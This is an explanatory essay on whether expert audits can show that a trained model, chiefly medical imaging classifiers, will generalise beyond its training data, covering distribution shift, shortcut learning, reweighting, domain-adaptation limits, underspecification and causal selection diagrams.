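# Can expert audits check that a model generalises beyond its training data?

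## What an expert audit of a trained model is

An expert audit is a structured review of a trained machine-learning model by people who know its subject, and it ends in a verdict on the model as a whole. For example, dermatologists might audit a model that sorts photographs of moles, or hospital physicians might audit one that predicts which patients will deteriorate. The reason for the review is usually a worry about generalisation: the model scores well on data like its training data, but it may do worse on data that differ, such as another hospital's patients or images from next year's scanner. The direct way to find out is external validation, which measures the finished model's performance on labelled data from a place, time or group that its developers did not use. Such data are often missing when the decision has to be made. A specialist who can see what the model relies on might be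 able to predict a failure without them, but how often specialists can do this is an open question.

### Training and the held-out test

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to a category, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for a chest X-ray. Developers build one by collecting inputs with known answers and running an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers closely match the known ones. They customarily divide the data into three parts, as Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) describe in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They use one part to set the parameters, another to make choices such as when to stop training, and the third, the test set, only to measure the result. The training sample is the data the model learned from, and a held-out test uses data set aside from the same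 source.

The held-out test guards against memorisation, since a model that has merely stored its training cases does badly on cases it has not seen. It guards against little else, because developers usually split a collection at random, so any quirk of the collection appears in both the training and the test data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star was at the top right or bottom left of its picture, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures that followed this pattern. On pictures that broke it, the network did no better than guessing, because it had learned position rather than shape. A rule based on shape or on the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would have got the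 same held-out score, so no test on data from that source could have distinguished the three rules.

Zech and colleagues found something similar in hospitals. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems and trained a pneumonia classifier on pooled films from two of them, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Their measure was the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen film with pneumonia above a randomly chosen film without it; 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The classifier scored 0.931 on held-out films from the two training hospitals and 0.815 on films from the third system, in Indiana. (The Indiana figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 Indiana films showed pneumonia.)

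The likely reason is that the classifier had learned which hospital each film came from. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of films were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. A rule that ignored the image and ranked films only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the pooled test. The classifier scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on NIH films alone, which is about as well as it did in Indiana. Telling the two hospitals apart raised its score on the pooled test but did not help in Indiana.

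To test whether the films revealed where they were taken, Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of films from the two training sites. A heatmap of the regions this network relied on highlighted, among other things, a metal token that radiology technicians place at the corner of the image. The well-known story of the X-ray classifier that reads a hospital tag comes from this heatmap, but retellings tend to attribute it to the pneumonia classifier, which Zech and colleagues did not show relying on the token. Their evidence about pneumonia prediction comes from a resampling experiment. When pneumonia was equally common at both training hospitals, a classifier scored 0.739 on held-out films and 0.732 in Indiana. When they resampled the data so that 9.9% of Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of NIH patients had pneumonia, the held-out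 score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. On average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH film were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so an auditor who had the token masked would have left most of the problem in place.

### Distribution shift

The target population is the set of cases that a model will meet in use. Distribution shift is any difference between the process that produced the training sample and the process that produces the target population. Write x for an input and y for its correct answer. A population then has a joint distribution p(x, y), which factors in two ways:

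p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

The simplest shifts change one factor and leave its partner alone.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, while the relation between input and answer, p(y | x), stays the same. For example, Mount Sinai's inpatient wards used Konica Minolta scanners, while its emergency department used Fujifilm scanners. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with inverted colours, so air looked white. A pneumonia classifier trained only on ward images would therefore be given unfamiliar images in the emergency department, although the disease would be the same.

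In label shift, the class frequencies, p(y), change while each class looks the same. The drop in pneumonia prevalence from 34.2% at Mount Sinai to 1.0% in Indiana is an extreme case. A classifier calibrated for Mount Sinai will overestimate the risk for most Indiana patients, even if it is good at recognising pneumonia.

Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), the relation between input and answer. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's films counted a film as positive when the radiologist's report raised pneumonia as a possibility. Labelling at the other two sites was stricter. The same film could therefore be positive in New York and negative in Indiana, and a model that gave the correct answer by Mount Sinai's standard would then be marked wrong in Indiana.

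In real hospitals, these shifts usually occur together. Most Mount Sinai films came from portable machines, used for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, and all the Indiana films came from outpatients, so the machines, the severity of illness and the frequency of disease changed together. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) divides shifts in medicine more finely, into five kinds: changes in the patient population, how people annotate cases, prevalence, how disease appears, and how machines acquire the data.

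Performance can also drop on new data from the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a Covid-19 X-ray classifier on two collections from one institution. It scored an AUC of 0.76 on the collection that had supplied its training data and 0.67 on another, which began within a month of the first but continued for almost eleven months after the first had ended. Possible causes of such a drop include a shift in the data and a lucky original split, and the team redrew the training set 200 times as part of their investigation.

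### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it is not causal. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of the height of the tide and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither affects the other, but the correlation is stable enough to be useful for prediction. Machine-learning researchers usually define "spurious" differently. Of the 287 papers that Bell and Wang reviewed, only 12 relied on causation. The most common criterion, used in 126 papers, was whether the correlation generalises.

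For an audit, a spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the answer that holds in the sample but not reliably outside it. A shortcut is a model's reliance on such a link. The definition is incomplete until we specify which data count as "outside". Bell and Wang point out that researchers rarely say which new data they mean, and that no correlation holds in every conceivable population.

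Judging whether a model relies on the right features can take knowledge that isn't in the images. For example, doctors treat a pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with air trapped around it, by inserting a chest tube, so many of the X-rays labelled pneumothorax show a tube. Zech and colleagues note that a model that detects tubes may generalise well, because the practice is common everywhere, and still be of little use. Patients in an emergency department don't have a tube yet, so the model could miss exactly the people who need one. A tube and a rim of trapped air are both patterns in the pixels that accompany the label, so an auditor has to know that the tube is inserted after the diagnosis to recognise the problem.

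*Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023) makes the same distinction between accompanying features that come from treatment, such as a catheter in a pneumonia patient, and those that belong to the illness, such as lung congestion in a patient with an enlarged heart. Three radiologists marked such features in the original images. Sometimes one model uses both defensible and indefensible features. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a hip-fracture classifier that relied on the patient's age and gender, the scanner model and the hospital department. Age is a real risk factor for hip fracture, but the department reflects the hospital's routines, which can change without any change in patients' bones.

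Experts can also lack the subject knowledge to judge what a model relies on. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) showed that classifiers could separate Covid-19 from pneumonia using traces of the data source, and urged developers to check what a model has learned even when all the images come from one hospital. But radiologists do not routinely or accurately diagnose Covid-19 from a chest X-ray alone. An expert auditing such a model can object if it relies on a text marker, but has no settled standard for judging its use of some faint texture in the lung.

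### The auditors, their material and their verdict

Liu and colleagues wrote their audit procedure for hospitals as well as for developers. They want developers, users and domain experts involved, and they expect that health-care workers who had no part in the design will often run the audit. What these people get to see varies a good deal:

- Data, or at least a datasheet that describes how the developers collected and labelled them. Liu and colleagues give the full training data low priority, because errors on those data have little to do with errors in use, but a datasheet can reveal which patients are scarce.
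- Errors. The auditors go through false positives and false negatives for common elements, and for surprises such as a fracture detector missing an extremely obvious fracture.
- Explanations, meaning any output intended to show a person why the model gave its answer. For images this is often a saliency map, a coloured overlay that scores each region by its influence.
- Altered inputs, which let auditors see whether a change that should not matter changes the answer.
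- Internal parts, meaning the model's code and parameters. Companies rarely open these to outsiders, and Liu and colleagues think that auditors can get most of the benefit by submitting new cases and reading the outputs.

An auditor judges the rule that produces all of a model's outputs, while a clinician at the bedside decides whether to accept one output for one patient. A single case is weak evidence about the rule. A sound model will sometimes be wrong, and a model that recognises Mount Sinai's films will often be right at Mount Sinai, so a doctor there who checks its answers one at a time may notice nothing wrong. Liu and colleagues distinguish an error, which may happen once, from a failure mode, which is a tendency to go wrong under certain conditions. They also count a correct output as an error when the model clearly reached it by a flawed route, because this signals a high risk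 of later errors. Even people looking at the whole collection can miss the relevant difference between images. Zech and colleagues noticed the inverted colours of the emergency films only when they went through images by hand, after a network had already separated the two departments' films with 100% accuracy.

### Face validation, and the difference between a defect and a certificate

Asking experts whether a model behaves sensibly is older than machine learning. *History of Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (Sargent and Balci, 2017) traces the testing of models back to operations research in the 1940s, and simulation on digital computers to the 1950s. Validation got little attention at first because most of the effort went into building the simulations and getting them to run. It got more attention in the 1970s, partly because the United States Congress asked in 1974 whether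 the government's computer models were correct.

One technique simulation modellers use is face validation, which Sargent (2013), in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, defines as asking people who know the real system whether the model, its behaviour or both are reasonable. In *Human reliability assessment of intelligent coal mine hoist system*, two experienced hoist operators and two scholars of mine safety judged a model's structure and probabilities. The researchers recruited new people because the four experts who had supplied the model's starting probabilities were unlikely to dispute them. All four new reviewers approved. *Why should we apply ABM for decision analysis for infectious diseases?* describes a variant from work on dengue fever, in which the modellers followed the simulation from a single agent's viewpoint to see how often mosquitoes bit a person and how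 many of them carried the infection. *Agent-based dynamic knowledge representation of Pseudomonas aeruginosa virulence activation* makes face validity the first tier of validation but calls it "a low bar".

An expert audit of a trained model uses the same method, but lacks the main advantage of having written assumptions to check. People write down a simulation's assumptions, so a hoist operator can disagree with a particular link in the diagram. The network that Zech and colleagues used had 6,963,081 parameters and no written assumptions about pneumonia. Its auditors have to infer the rule it follows before they can call that rule unreasonable, and they may infer it wrongly.

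Simulation modellers also recognised early that it takes less evidence to show that a model is invalid than to show that it is valid. Under Sargent's rule, a model is invalid if it lacks the required accuracy under any one set of conditions in its intended domain, but passing under many conditions does not guarantee that it is valid throughout. An auditor can therefore report a defect on the basis of one well-documented failure, whereas a claim that the model will work elsewhere covers every condition in the target population, including those nobody thought to examine. Ruling out shortcuts is not enough to support that claim, since a classifier that uses only the lungs in a chest X-ray can still fail where doctors label films by a stricter standard. The claim also means little until somebody has specified where the model will be used and how accurate it must be there, which Sargent wants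 settled before development starts or very soon after.

Liu and colleagues intend their risk analysis to guide critical thinking, not to establish that a system is acceptable, and they warn against treating its risk scores as a measure of safety. The audit outcomes they list are retraining, a different decision threshold, more human oversight, restricted use and withdrawal.

Yet someone still has to decide whether to use the model, and that decision can be wrong in two ways. Sargent and Balci call the chance of rejecting a valid model the model builder's risk and the chance of accepting an invalid one the model user's risk. For an audit that passes or flags each model, the builder's risk is the false alarm rate, the share of sound models that the audit flags. The user's risk is the share of defective models it passes, or one minus the audit's sensitivity.

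## What a sample can and cannot show about new data

### Stating the claim

Before auditors look at the model, they should write down the target population, how they expect it to differ from the training sample, and how much accuracy they are willing to lose. For a mole classifier, they might write that general practices will use it on phone photographs for the next two years, that the photographs will be blurrier and melanomas rarer than in the training sample, and that accuracy will fall by no more than five points.

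In *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization*, Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023) borrow from drug trials the requirement that investigators define the population to which a finding applies. (NLP is natural language processing, the handling of text by computers.) When a language model fails on a new dataset, researchers often reply that the data were "out of distribution". Elangovan and colleagues object that this explains little, because almost any text qualifies if nobody has defined the distribution. A vague audit claim has the same defect, since no later result could contradict it. Naming the shifts that a claim covers makes it possible to prove the claim wrong, and lets statisticians compute the model's worst performance under those shifts.

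### Two models and a tag

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 labelled photographs of skin lesions, half of them malignant. Staff put a paper tag beside a lesion after a positive biopsy, but they sometimes forget or tag the wrong one, so the tag matches the label in 95% of the photographs. Model A relies on the lesion and is right 90% of the time. Model B relies only on the tag. At a second clinic, staff use the same tags for something unrelated to the diagnosis, and half of the lesions have one. If A's mistakes are independent of the tag, the expected counts per 1,000 photographs are as follows.

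| | Training clinic | Second clinic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both models right | 855 | 450 |
| Only A right | 45 | 450 |
| Only B right | 95 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 50 |
| Accuracy of A | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy of B | 95% | 50% |

A developer who relies on the held-out test will choose B, which is no more accurate than a coin toss at the second clinic. B's accuracy is the share of photographs whose tag matches the label, so B is the better model wherever that share exceeds 90%. The training clinic's photographs contain no information about that share at another clinic, so a million more of them would make the 95% estimate more precise without helping to estimate the other clinic's share.

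Combining the two clues doesn't help. When the lesion and the tag point to different answers, the tag is right in 95 of 140 cases at the training clinic, so the rule with the best held-out score is B, which always follows the tag. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this a structural failure, meaning that the most accurate rule on the sample is the wrong one to use in practice. They cite a real skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous.

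The sample contains evidence about which rule a model follows. The tag is misleading in 50 of the 1,000 photographs. B gets all 50 wrong and A gets 45 right, so an auditor who sorts the photographs by tag will notice B's problem. But the auditor has to think of checking the tag, and has to learn from another source how the second clinic uses it.

### Reweighting the sample

Sometimes the auditors have inputs from the target population without the correct answers, such as a month of unread X-rays. If the target population differs from the sample only in its mix of cases, they can adjust the error estimate for the new mix. Suppose a classifier errs on 4% of X-rays from fixed machines and 12% of X-rays from portable ones. The sample is 80% fixed and 20% portable, so the overall error is 5.6%. At a hospital where 70% of X-rays are portable, the expected error is 0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 12% = 9.6%.

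The general formula does this for every kind of input at once. Write p for the distribution that produced the sample and q for the target population. The error of a model f in the target population is

error in q = average over p of [ q(x) / p(x) ] × 1[ f(x) ≠ y ]

where the last factor is 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right. Each portable film counts 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 times and each fixed film 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 times. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, state the two assumptions behind it. The shift must be a covariate shift, so p(y | x) = q(y | x), and every input that can occur in the target population must also be able to occur in the sample. Under label shift, the weights are q(y)/p(y) instead.

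The formula fails badly on the tag. Each photograph can be described by two features, A's reading of the lesion and whether a tag is present. The two features give the same answer in 860 of 1,000 photographs at the training clinic and in 500 of 1,000 at the second. Reweighting the training clinic's photographs to match the second clinic's mix gives an estimated error of 34% for A and 16% for B, but the true errors there are 10% and 50%. The estimates rank the models in the wrong order because, when the features disagree, the tag is right 68% of the time at the training clinic but only 10% of the time at the second.

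Describing each photograph pixel by pixel might make the relation between input and answer stable, since a lesion is malignant or benign whatever lies next to it. But the formula would then have nothing to reweight, because no photograph from the second clinic would be identical to one from the first. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) makes the general point that when possible inputs far outnumber sampled ones, the same input rarely appears in both samples, and any set of labels is then consistent with the assumption that the relation is stable. An auditor can describe inputs more coarsely to avoid this problem, but then the assumption may be false.

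A rougher guarantee needs less information about the target population. In the lecture slides *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David (2012) shows that if no kind of input is more than k times as common in the target population as in the sample, and the labelling is the same in both, the model's error on the target is at most k times its error on the sample. For the X-rays, k is 3.5 and the upper limit on the error is 19.6%, about double the true figure. Ben-David notes that the result is meaningless unless the model can get its sample error close to zero. With a sample error of 10% and k = 10, the limit is 100%.

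### New cases unlike anything in the sample

Let m be the share of target cases unlike anything sampled, and e the error rate on the remaining cases after any reweighting. The sample contains no evidence about the model's error on the unfamiliar cases, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. The overall error therefore lies in this range:

(1 − m) × e ≤ error ≤ (1 − m) × e + m

If e is 5% and m is 10%, the error is between 4.5% and 14.5%. The range is always m wide, so collecting more data from the old source does not narrow it. If a hospital cannot tolerate more than 8% error, then with the same e, the bound alone shows that the model meets this limit only if m is below about 3.2%.

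*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) proposes a similar bound, based on how much of the target's range of inputs the sample covers, and argues that requiring the two populations to have similar densities is often wasteful. Portable films can be rare in the sample and common in use without harm, as long as the sample has enough of them to measure the error on them.

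But the sample doesn't determine which cases count as unfamiliar either, so somebody has to decide. Every photograph from a new camera differs from every old one in some respect, so m could be 100%, but it could also be zero if the difference is a faint colour cast that doesn't affect the model.

### Why no method works for every shift

Garg and colleagues prove a general form of this limit. Suppose the auditors have unlimited labelled data from the sample's source and unlimited unlabelled data from the target population. They can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target population if and only if their assumptions leave exactly one possible relation q(y | x) between input and answer there. If an input could still have either of two answers, some classifier would be right about it in one case and wrong in the other, and the auditors could not tell from the data which case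 holds.

In a made-up example, a classifier diagnoses pneumonia whenever the lungs look cloudy on an X-ray. At the old hospital, half of the patients have pneumonia. The lungs look cloudy in 90% of patients with pneumonia and 30% of those without it, so 60% of all X-rays are cloudy and the classifier's error rate is 20%. The new hospital's X-rays are unlabelled, and 78% of them are cloudy.

- If the new hospital simply has more pneumonia, and pneumonia looks the same as before, then 80% of its patients must have the disease. The error is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%.
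- If outlying clinics forward films because they look cloudy, each kind of film means what it meant before. At the old hospital, 75% of cloudy films and 12.5% of clear ones came from patients with pneumonia. The error is 0.78 × 25% + 0.22 × 12.5% = 22%.

The same films are compatible with an error either lower or higher than the old one. Garg and colleagues construct a similar pair of cases with overlapping bell curves, and conclude that any method that is right about one kind of shift will be wrong about the other. A doctor who knows whether there is an epidemic, or whether the clinics have begun to filter what they send, can quickly choose between the two calculations.

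Methods that estimate accuracy without labels can still be useful. Garg and colleagues' own method uses the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out cases below it equals the model's error rate on those cases. The share of new cases below the same threshold is then their estimate of the error rate on the new data. On a range of image and text datasets, their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They also say that the method must fail on some shifts, and the tag case is a simple example. B's confidence depends only on whether there is a tag, and half of the lesions at each clinic have one, so the method would predict that B is still 95% accurate.

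Ben-David and colleagues studied the related problem of learning a good model for the target population from labelled sample data and unlabelled target data. In one of their examples, points lie at small, equal steps along a line. The sample contains only the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target population contains only the even-numbered points, all labelled 1. Because no point belongs to both, the same relation between input and answer trivially holds in both. The two sets are so finely interleaved that their inputs look alike. Yet a model that fits the sample perfectly by answering 0 everywhere is wrong about every target point.

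Real patients are not arranged like this, but the example shows which assumptions are too weak. Ben-David and colleagues prove that no learning method is guaranteed to succeed just because the relation between input and answer is stable and the inputs are similar. The same is true if the relation is stable and some rule works well in both places. They also construct pairs of tasks with indistinguishable training data in which reweighting greatly improves learning for one task and ruins it for the other.

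Even under stronger assumptions, a learner may need an impossible amount of data. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In the version on Ben-David's slides, the sample covers every part of the target population at least half as densely as the target does, and the learner knows a small family of rules that contains a perfect one. To reach 10% error with 90% confidence, the learner may still need about √(0.6 × N) examples, where N is the number of possible inputs. For black-and-white pictures of 8 by 8 pixels, that is more than three billion examples.

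These results describe worst cases over all conceivable tasks, and most concern learning a model, whereas an auditor judges one that already exists. They do not make it likely that a particular mole classifier will fail, but they do mean that a guarantee of its success needs an assumption beyond what the sample and some unlabelled new cases can provide.

### Equally accurate models that behave differently

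If the tag matched the label in 90% of photographs instead of 95%, A and B would have the same held-out score. Training could then produce either one, depending on incidental choices such as the random numbers it starts from. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data. This differs from the structural failure above because a sound model is now among the best-scoring ones, but the developers have no assurance of getting it.

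Their simplest illustration is an epidemic. In the standard model, infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference, not β and D separately. The growth rate is 0.3 a day both when β = 1.3 and D = 1 and when β = 0.35 and D = 20, so the two settings fit the early counts equally well. But the outbreak peaks with about 3% of the population infected at once under the first setting and about 58% under the second. Epidemiologists use outside knowledge, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus, to narrow down D.

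D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same thing in large neural networks. They trained ten models to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The models differed only in the random numbers used to start the last stage of training. Their AUCs were close together on the ordinary test set of 3,712 images but more spread out on 287 images from a type of camera absent from training. The smaller number of images does not easily explain the wider spread (one-sided p = 0.007). The models' calibration, which is the match between predicted risk and actual frequency, could also differ on the new camera type. Two models had nearly identical calibration on all four familiar types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

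The evidence from dermatology is weaker. Ten classifiers of skin conditions, again identical except for their random start, varied more in accuracy within some skin types than they did overall. The extra variation was hard to attribute to chance for only one of the four skin types the team tested (p = 0.03), and D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory. The evidence is clearer for language models that rate how similar two sentences are. A hundred of them had test scores between 0.87 and 0.90, but the correlation between their associations of jobs with gender and the real proportion of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. All these models date from 2020 or earlier, but the argument does not depend on their size or design.

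An expert's verdict therefore applies to one trained model. If developers retrain it, even on the same data with the same code, the new model may rely on something else, so experts have to examine the new model too. Teams can also train several copies and see where they disagree. In D'Amour and colleagues' tests of a standard image classifier, pairs of copies gave different answers on about 25% of ordinary photographs and 51% of photographs of the same kinds of object in unusual settings. Such disagreement shows where the training data left the answer open. Agreement is less informative, because ten copies of B would all give the same answers at the second clinic.

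### What an expert adds

These results all leave room for outside knowledge about how the two populations are related. Ben-David and colleagues think that a useful assumption should be precise enough to support a proof and also something a domain expert can judge, and that very few of the assumptions in use in 2010 met both requirements. A radiologist, for example, may know exactly why this month's films are cloudier but has no opinion about the distance between two probability distributions.

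Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, write such knowledge down in a selection diagram. They start with a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. They then add markers that point to the variables whose causes differ between the two populations. For the skin clinics, the diagram would have one arrow from malignancy to the appearance of the lesion and another from malignancy to the tag. A marker would point to the tag, because the two clinics use tags differently.

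The missing markers matter as much as the ones on the diagram, because each omission is an assumption. Leaving a marker off the lesion's appearance means assuming that malignant lesions look the same at both clinics. A dermatologist can dispute that, for example because the second clinic has more patients with dark skin, on which the same disease may look different. Pearl and Bareinboim stress that investigators cannot deduce causal assumptions like this from observational data. Investigators have to be prepared to defend them on scientific grounds.

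A diagram can also show when an adjustment that seems sensible is a mistake. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) compares several ways two populations can differ. In one case, their age distributions differ. In another, the ages match, but the relation between age and some measured variable, such as language score, differs. Suppose researchers have measured a treatment's effect in one city and want to know it in another. If the ages differ, they should weight the effect at each age by the second city's age distribution. If only the link between age and language score differs, the effect carries over unchanged, and weighting by language score would introduce an error. Either case could produce the same difference in language scores between the cities. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) addresses how to decide, from an arbitrary diagram, whether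 the populations have enough in common for a transfer.

This theory is about transferring treatment effects from experiments, so it doesn't directly cover a classifier's accuracy. Auditors can use its diagrams to state what they think is stable, but they also need to know which parts of a diagram the model relies on.

### From good reasons to a verdict

Suppose the experts have looked at explanations of a model's answers and found every reason sensible. To conclude that the model will generalise, they need four premises:

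- The explanations are faithful, so the reasons they display are the ones that produced the answers.
- The list of reasons is complete.
- The experts are right about which relations will stay stable.
- New inputs will resemble the ones they reviewed.

The procedure that generates an explanation may highlight the lesion in a photograph even when the model based its answer on the tag. People can also attach a sound explanation to the wrong model, as retellings do with Zech and colleagues' heatmap. If an explanation isn't faithful to the model being audited, the experts are approving reasons that the model doesn't use.

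Completeness is hard to establish because reviewers tend to find the patterns they look for. Elangovan and colleagues examined a language model that picks out statements in biology abstracts that one protein phosphorylates another, a kind of chemical modification. They suspected that it relied on superficial cues, such as how close together the two protein names were. To check, they fitted a small decision tree that used mainly such cues and measured how well it matched the model's answers, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.55 against the correct answers and 0.73 against the model's answers, which suggests that the model relied on the cues more than the task warranted. On new abstracts the tree's agreement with the model's most confident answers rose to 0.85. When experts checked 30 of the model's confident positive answers there, 6 were correct, or 20%,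 compared with 62.5% on the test set. (Part of that drop may have another cause, since the share of positive answers that are correct also falls when true cases are rarer.)

The same method found nothing clear in a second model, built to find relations between proteins and chemicals, but that model may still have relied on cues the method missed. Elangovan and colleagues point out that their method works only if somebody thinks of the right cue in advance and a few cues dominate, while a large network may have learned thousands of rare ones.

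Experts can also misjudge whether a correlation is stable, or answer a different question. Bell and Wang found four grounds on which machine-learning researchers call a correlation bad: it is irrelevant to the task, it does not generalise, a human would not use it, or it is socially harmful. A dermatologist who says that a reason "looks right" may mean only that dermatologists use it too. Even when experts address the right question, some features are hard to classify as stable or unstable. D'Amour and colleagues describe a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records, where the time of a blood test mostly reflects routine. Staff take most samples in the morning and extra ones from patients who worry them, and these habits differ between hospitals. But kidney function also varies over the day, so the time of the test carries some physiological information.

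Even if the experts are right about everything they saw, their conclusions still depend on new inputs being familiar. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using pictures in which waterbirds usually appeared against water. When shown landscapes without birds, the classifiers on average labelled 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds. In a similar test, a hair-colour classifier trained on pictures in which most grey-haired people were men labelled 86.5% of bald men as grey-haired. Experts who had reviewed only pictures of birds, or only people with hair, would not have seen these errors.

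Shortcuts weaken a useful safeguard, the model's ability to flag unfamiliar inputs. Ming and colleagues set a detector to accept 95% of familiar pictures and counted how many unfamiliar ones it let through. When half of the waterbirds were on water, so that the background carried no information, the detector let through about 20% of one set of unrelated scenes. That share rose to 57% when 90% of the waterbirds were on water. For empty water and land scenes, it rose from 60% to 74%, but this smaller rise is uncertain because results varied so much between training runs.

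A favourable report from the experts supports the claim only as far as all four premises hold, but a single bad reason can be enough to refute it. If the experts show that the model follows the tag, and the second clinic's tags are unrelated to the diagnosis, the claim fails even if the model's other reasons are sensible.

But a bad reason refutes the claim only if it causes a larger loss of accuracy than the claim allows. Suppose a model relies on the tag in a random share w of photographs and on the lesion in the rest. Its accuracy is 0.90 + 0.05w at the training clinic and 0.90 − 0.40w at the second, a loss of 0.45w. If the claim allows a loss of five percentage points, the tag refutes it only when w exceeds 11%. An auditor who finds one heatmap with a bright spot on a tag therefore has reason to measure w. Refuting the claim also requires faithful explanations and correct knowledge of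 how the second clinic uses its tags. It does not require a complete list of the model's reasons, or any assurance about inputs that nobody has seen.

### When causal knowledge licenses a transfer

A defender of expert audits can reply that this standard of proof would rule out most of science, since researchers routinely apply laboratory findings outside the laboratory without first repeating every experiment in every place. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that the literature on generalising from studies consists mostly of "threats", or lists of what could go wrong. They think researchers list threats because it makes them look prudent, whereas stating an assumption explicitly would expose them to criticism. Pearl and Bareinboim would rather state the assumptions and work out what follows from them.

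Suppose model A recognises 84% of malignant lesions and 96% of benign ones, which gives the 90% accuracy at the training clinic. The experts draw a selection diagram for a general practice where only 2% of lesions are malignant. They put markers on the tag and on the frequency of malignancy, but not on how malignant and benign lesions look. If A relies only on the lesion, both recognition rates will stay the same, and its accuracy at the practice will be 0.02 × 84% + 0.98 × 96% = 95.8%. Only 30% of the lesions it flags will be malignant, compared with 95% at the training clinic. The experts have predicted both figures without any labelled photographs from the practice. The practice may decide not to use the model because of the second figure, even though its accuracy is higher there.

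This does justify transfer, which a held-out test could not have done, but only if the diagram is correct and A relies only on the lesion. The experts therefore still need faithful and complete explanations. They can check part of the diagram with the data they have. For instance, it implies that among malignant lesions at the training clinic, those with a tag look no different from those without one. If the tagged ones are larger and darker, the diagram is wrong, perhaps because staff also tag lesions that look dangerous. The diagram also has no marker on appearance, but this is a claim about the practice, so no test on the training clinic's data can check it. If labelled photographs from the practice later show that A recognises only 60% of malignant lesions there, then either malignant lesions look different at the practice or A was relying on something besides the lesion.

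## Reviewing the training data and the model's errors

Once the auditors have written down the claim, they usually start by examining how the training sample was collected and then review the model's errors on held-out cases.

### Where the data came from

The auditors need to know how cases got into the collection, who labelled them, and which sites and devices produced them. Liu and colleagues want a datasheet and a data flow diagram that traces each case from acquisition to the model, including cases the developers discarded. If the developers threw out blurred photographs, for example, the held-out score doesn't measure how the model performs on the blurred photographs that a general practice will take.

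The way people select cases can also bring their habits into the model. Hoogland (2022), in *Characterization and Mitigation of High-Confidence Errors*, worked on a Dutch transport inspectorate's model for finding vehicles that break the law. After a series of sessions between inspectors and data scientists, the revised model had fewer variables that reflected the inspectors' practice. Its precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 57% to 52%, but the baseline fell further, from 33% to 23%. Hoogland counts this as a 29% improvement relative to the baseline. Because the baseline also changed, it is hard to tell how much the inspectors contributed.

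Labels can be less accurate for some kinds of case than for others. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined MURA, a public collection of bone and joint X-rays in which each case is labelled normal or abnormal. Judged against a radiologist's review, the labels correctly marked 92% of the cases with fractures as abnormal but only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease. This is probably because radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports. A classifier trained on these labels had an AUC of 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative disease. Some of its apparent errors may be correct answers on mislabelled cases, so an auditor should check the label before attributing an error to the model.

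Differences between sites and devices are easy to miss if nobody recorded them. Oala, Murchison and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Health*, point out that auditors can't check whether a model still works when the device changes unless they know which device produced each input. Where the records exist, a simple plot can reveal these differences. Liu and colleagues plot brain scans from four sites and show that, before any correction, the largest differences are between sites.

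*Toward universal representations of the living* recommends checking the model itself by training a second classifier to predict which hospital or device an input came from, using the model's embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers that a network computes from an input before it gives an answer. If the classifier succeeds, the embeddings contain that information, although the model's answers may not depend on it.

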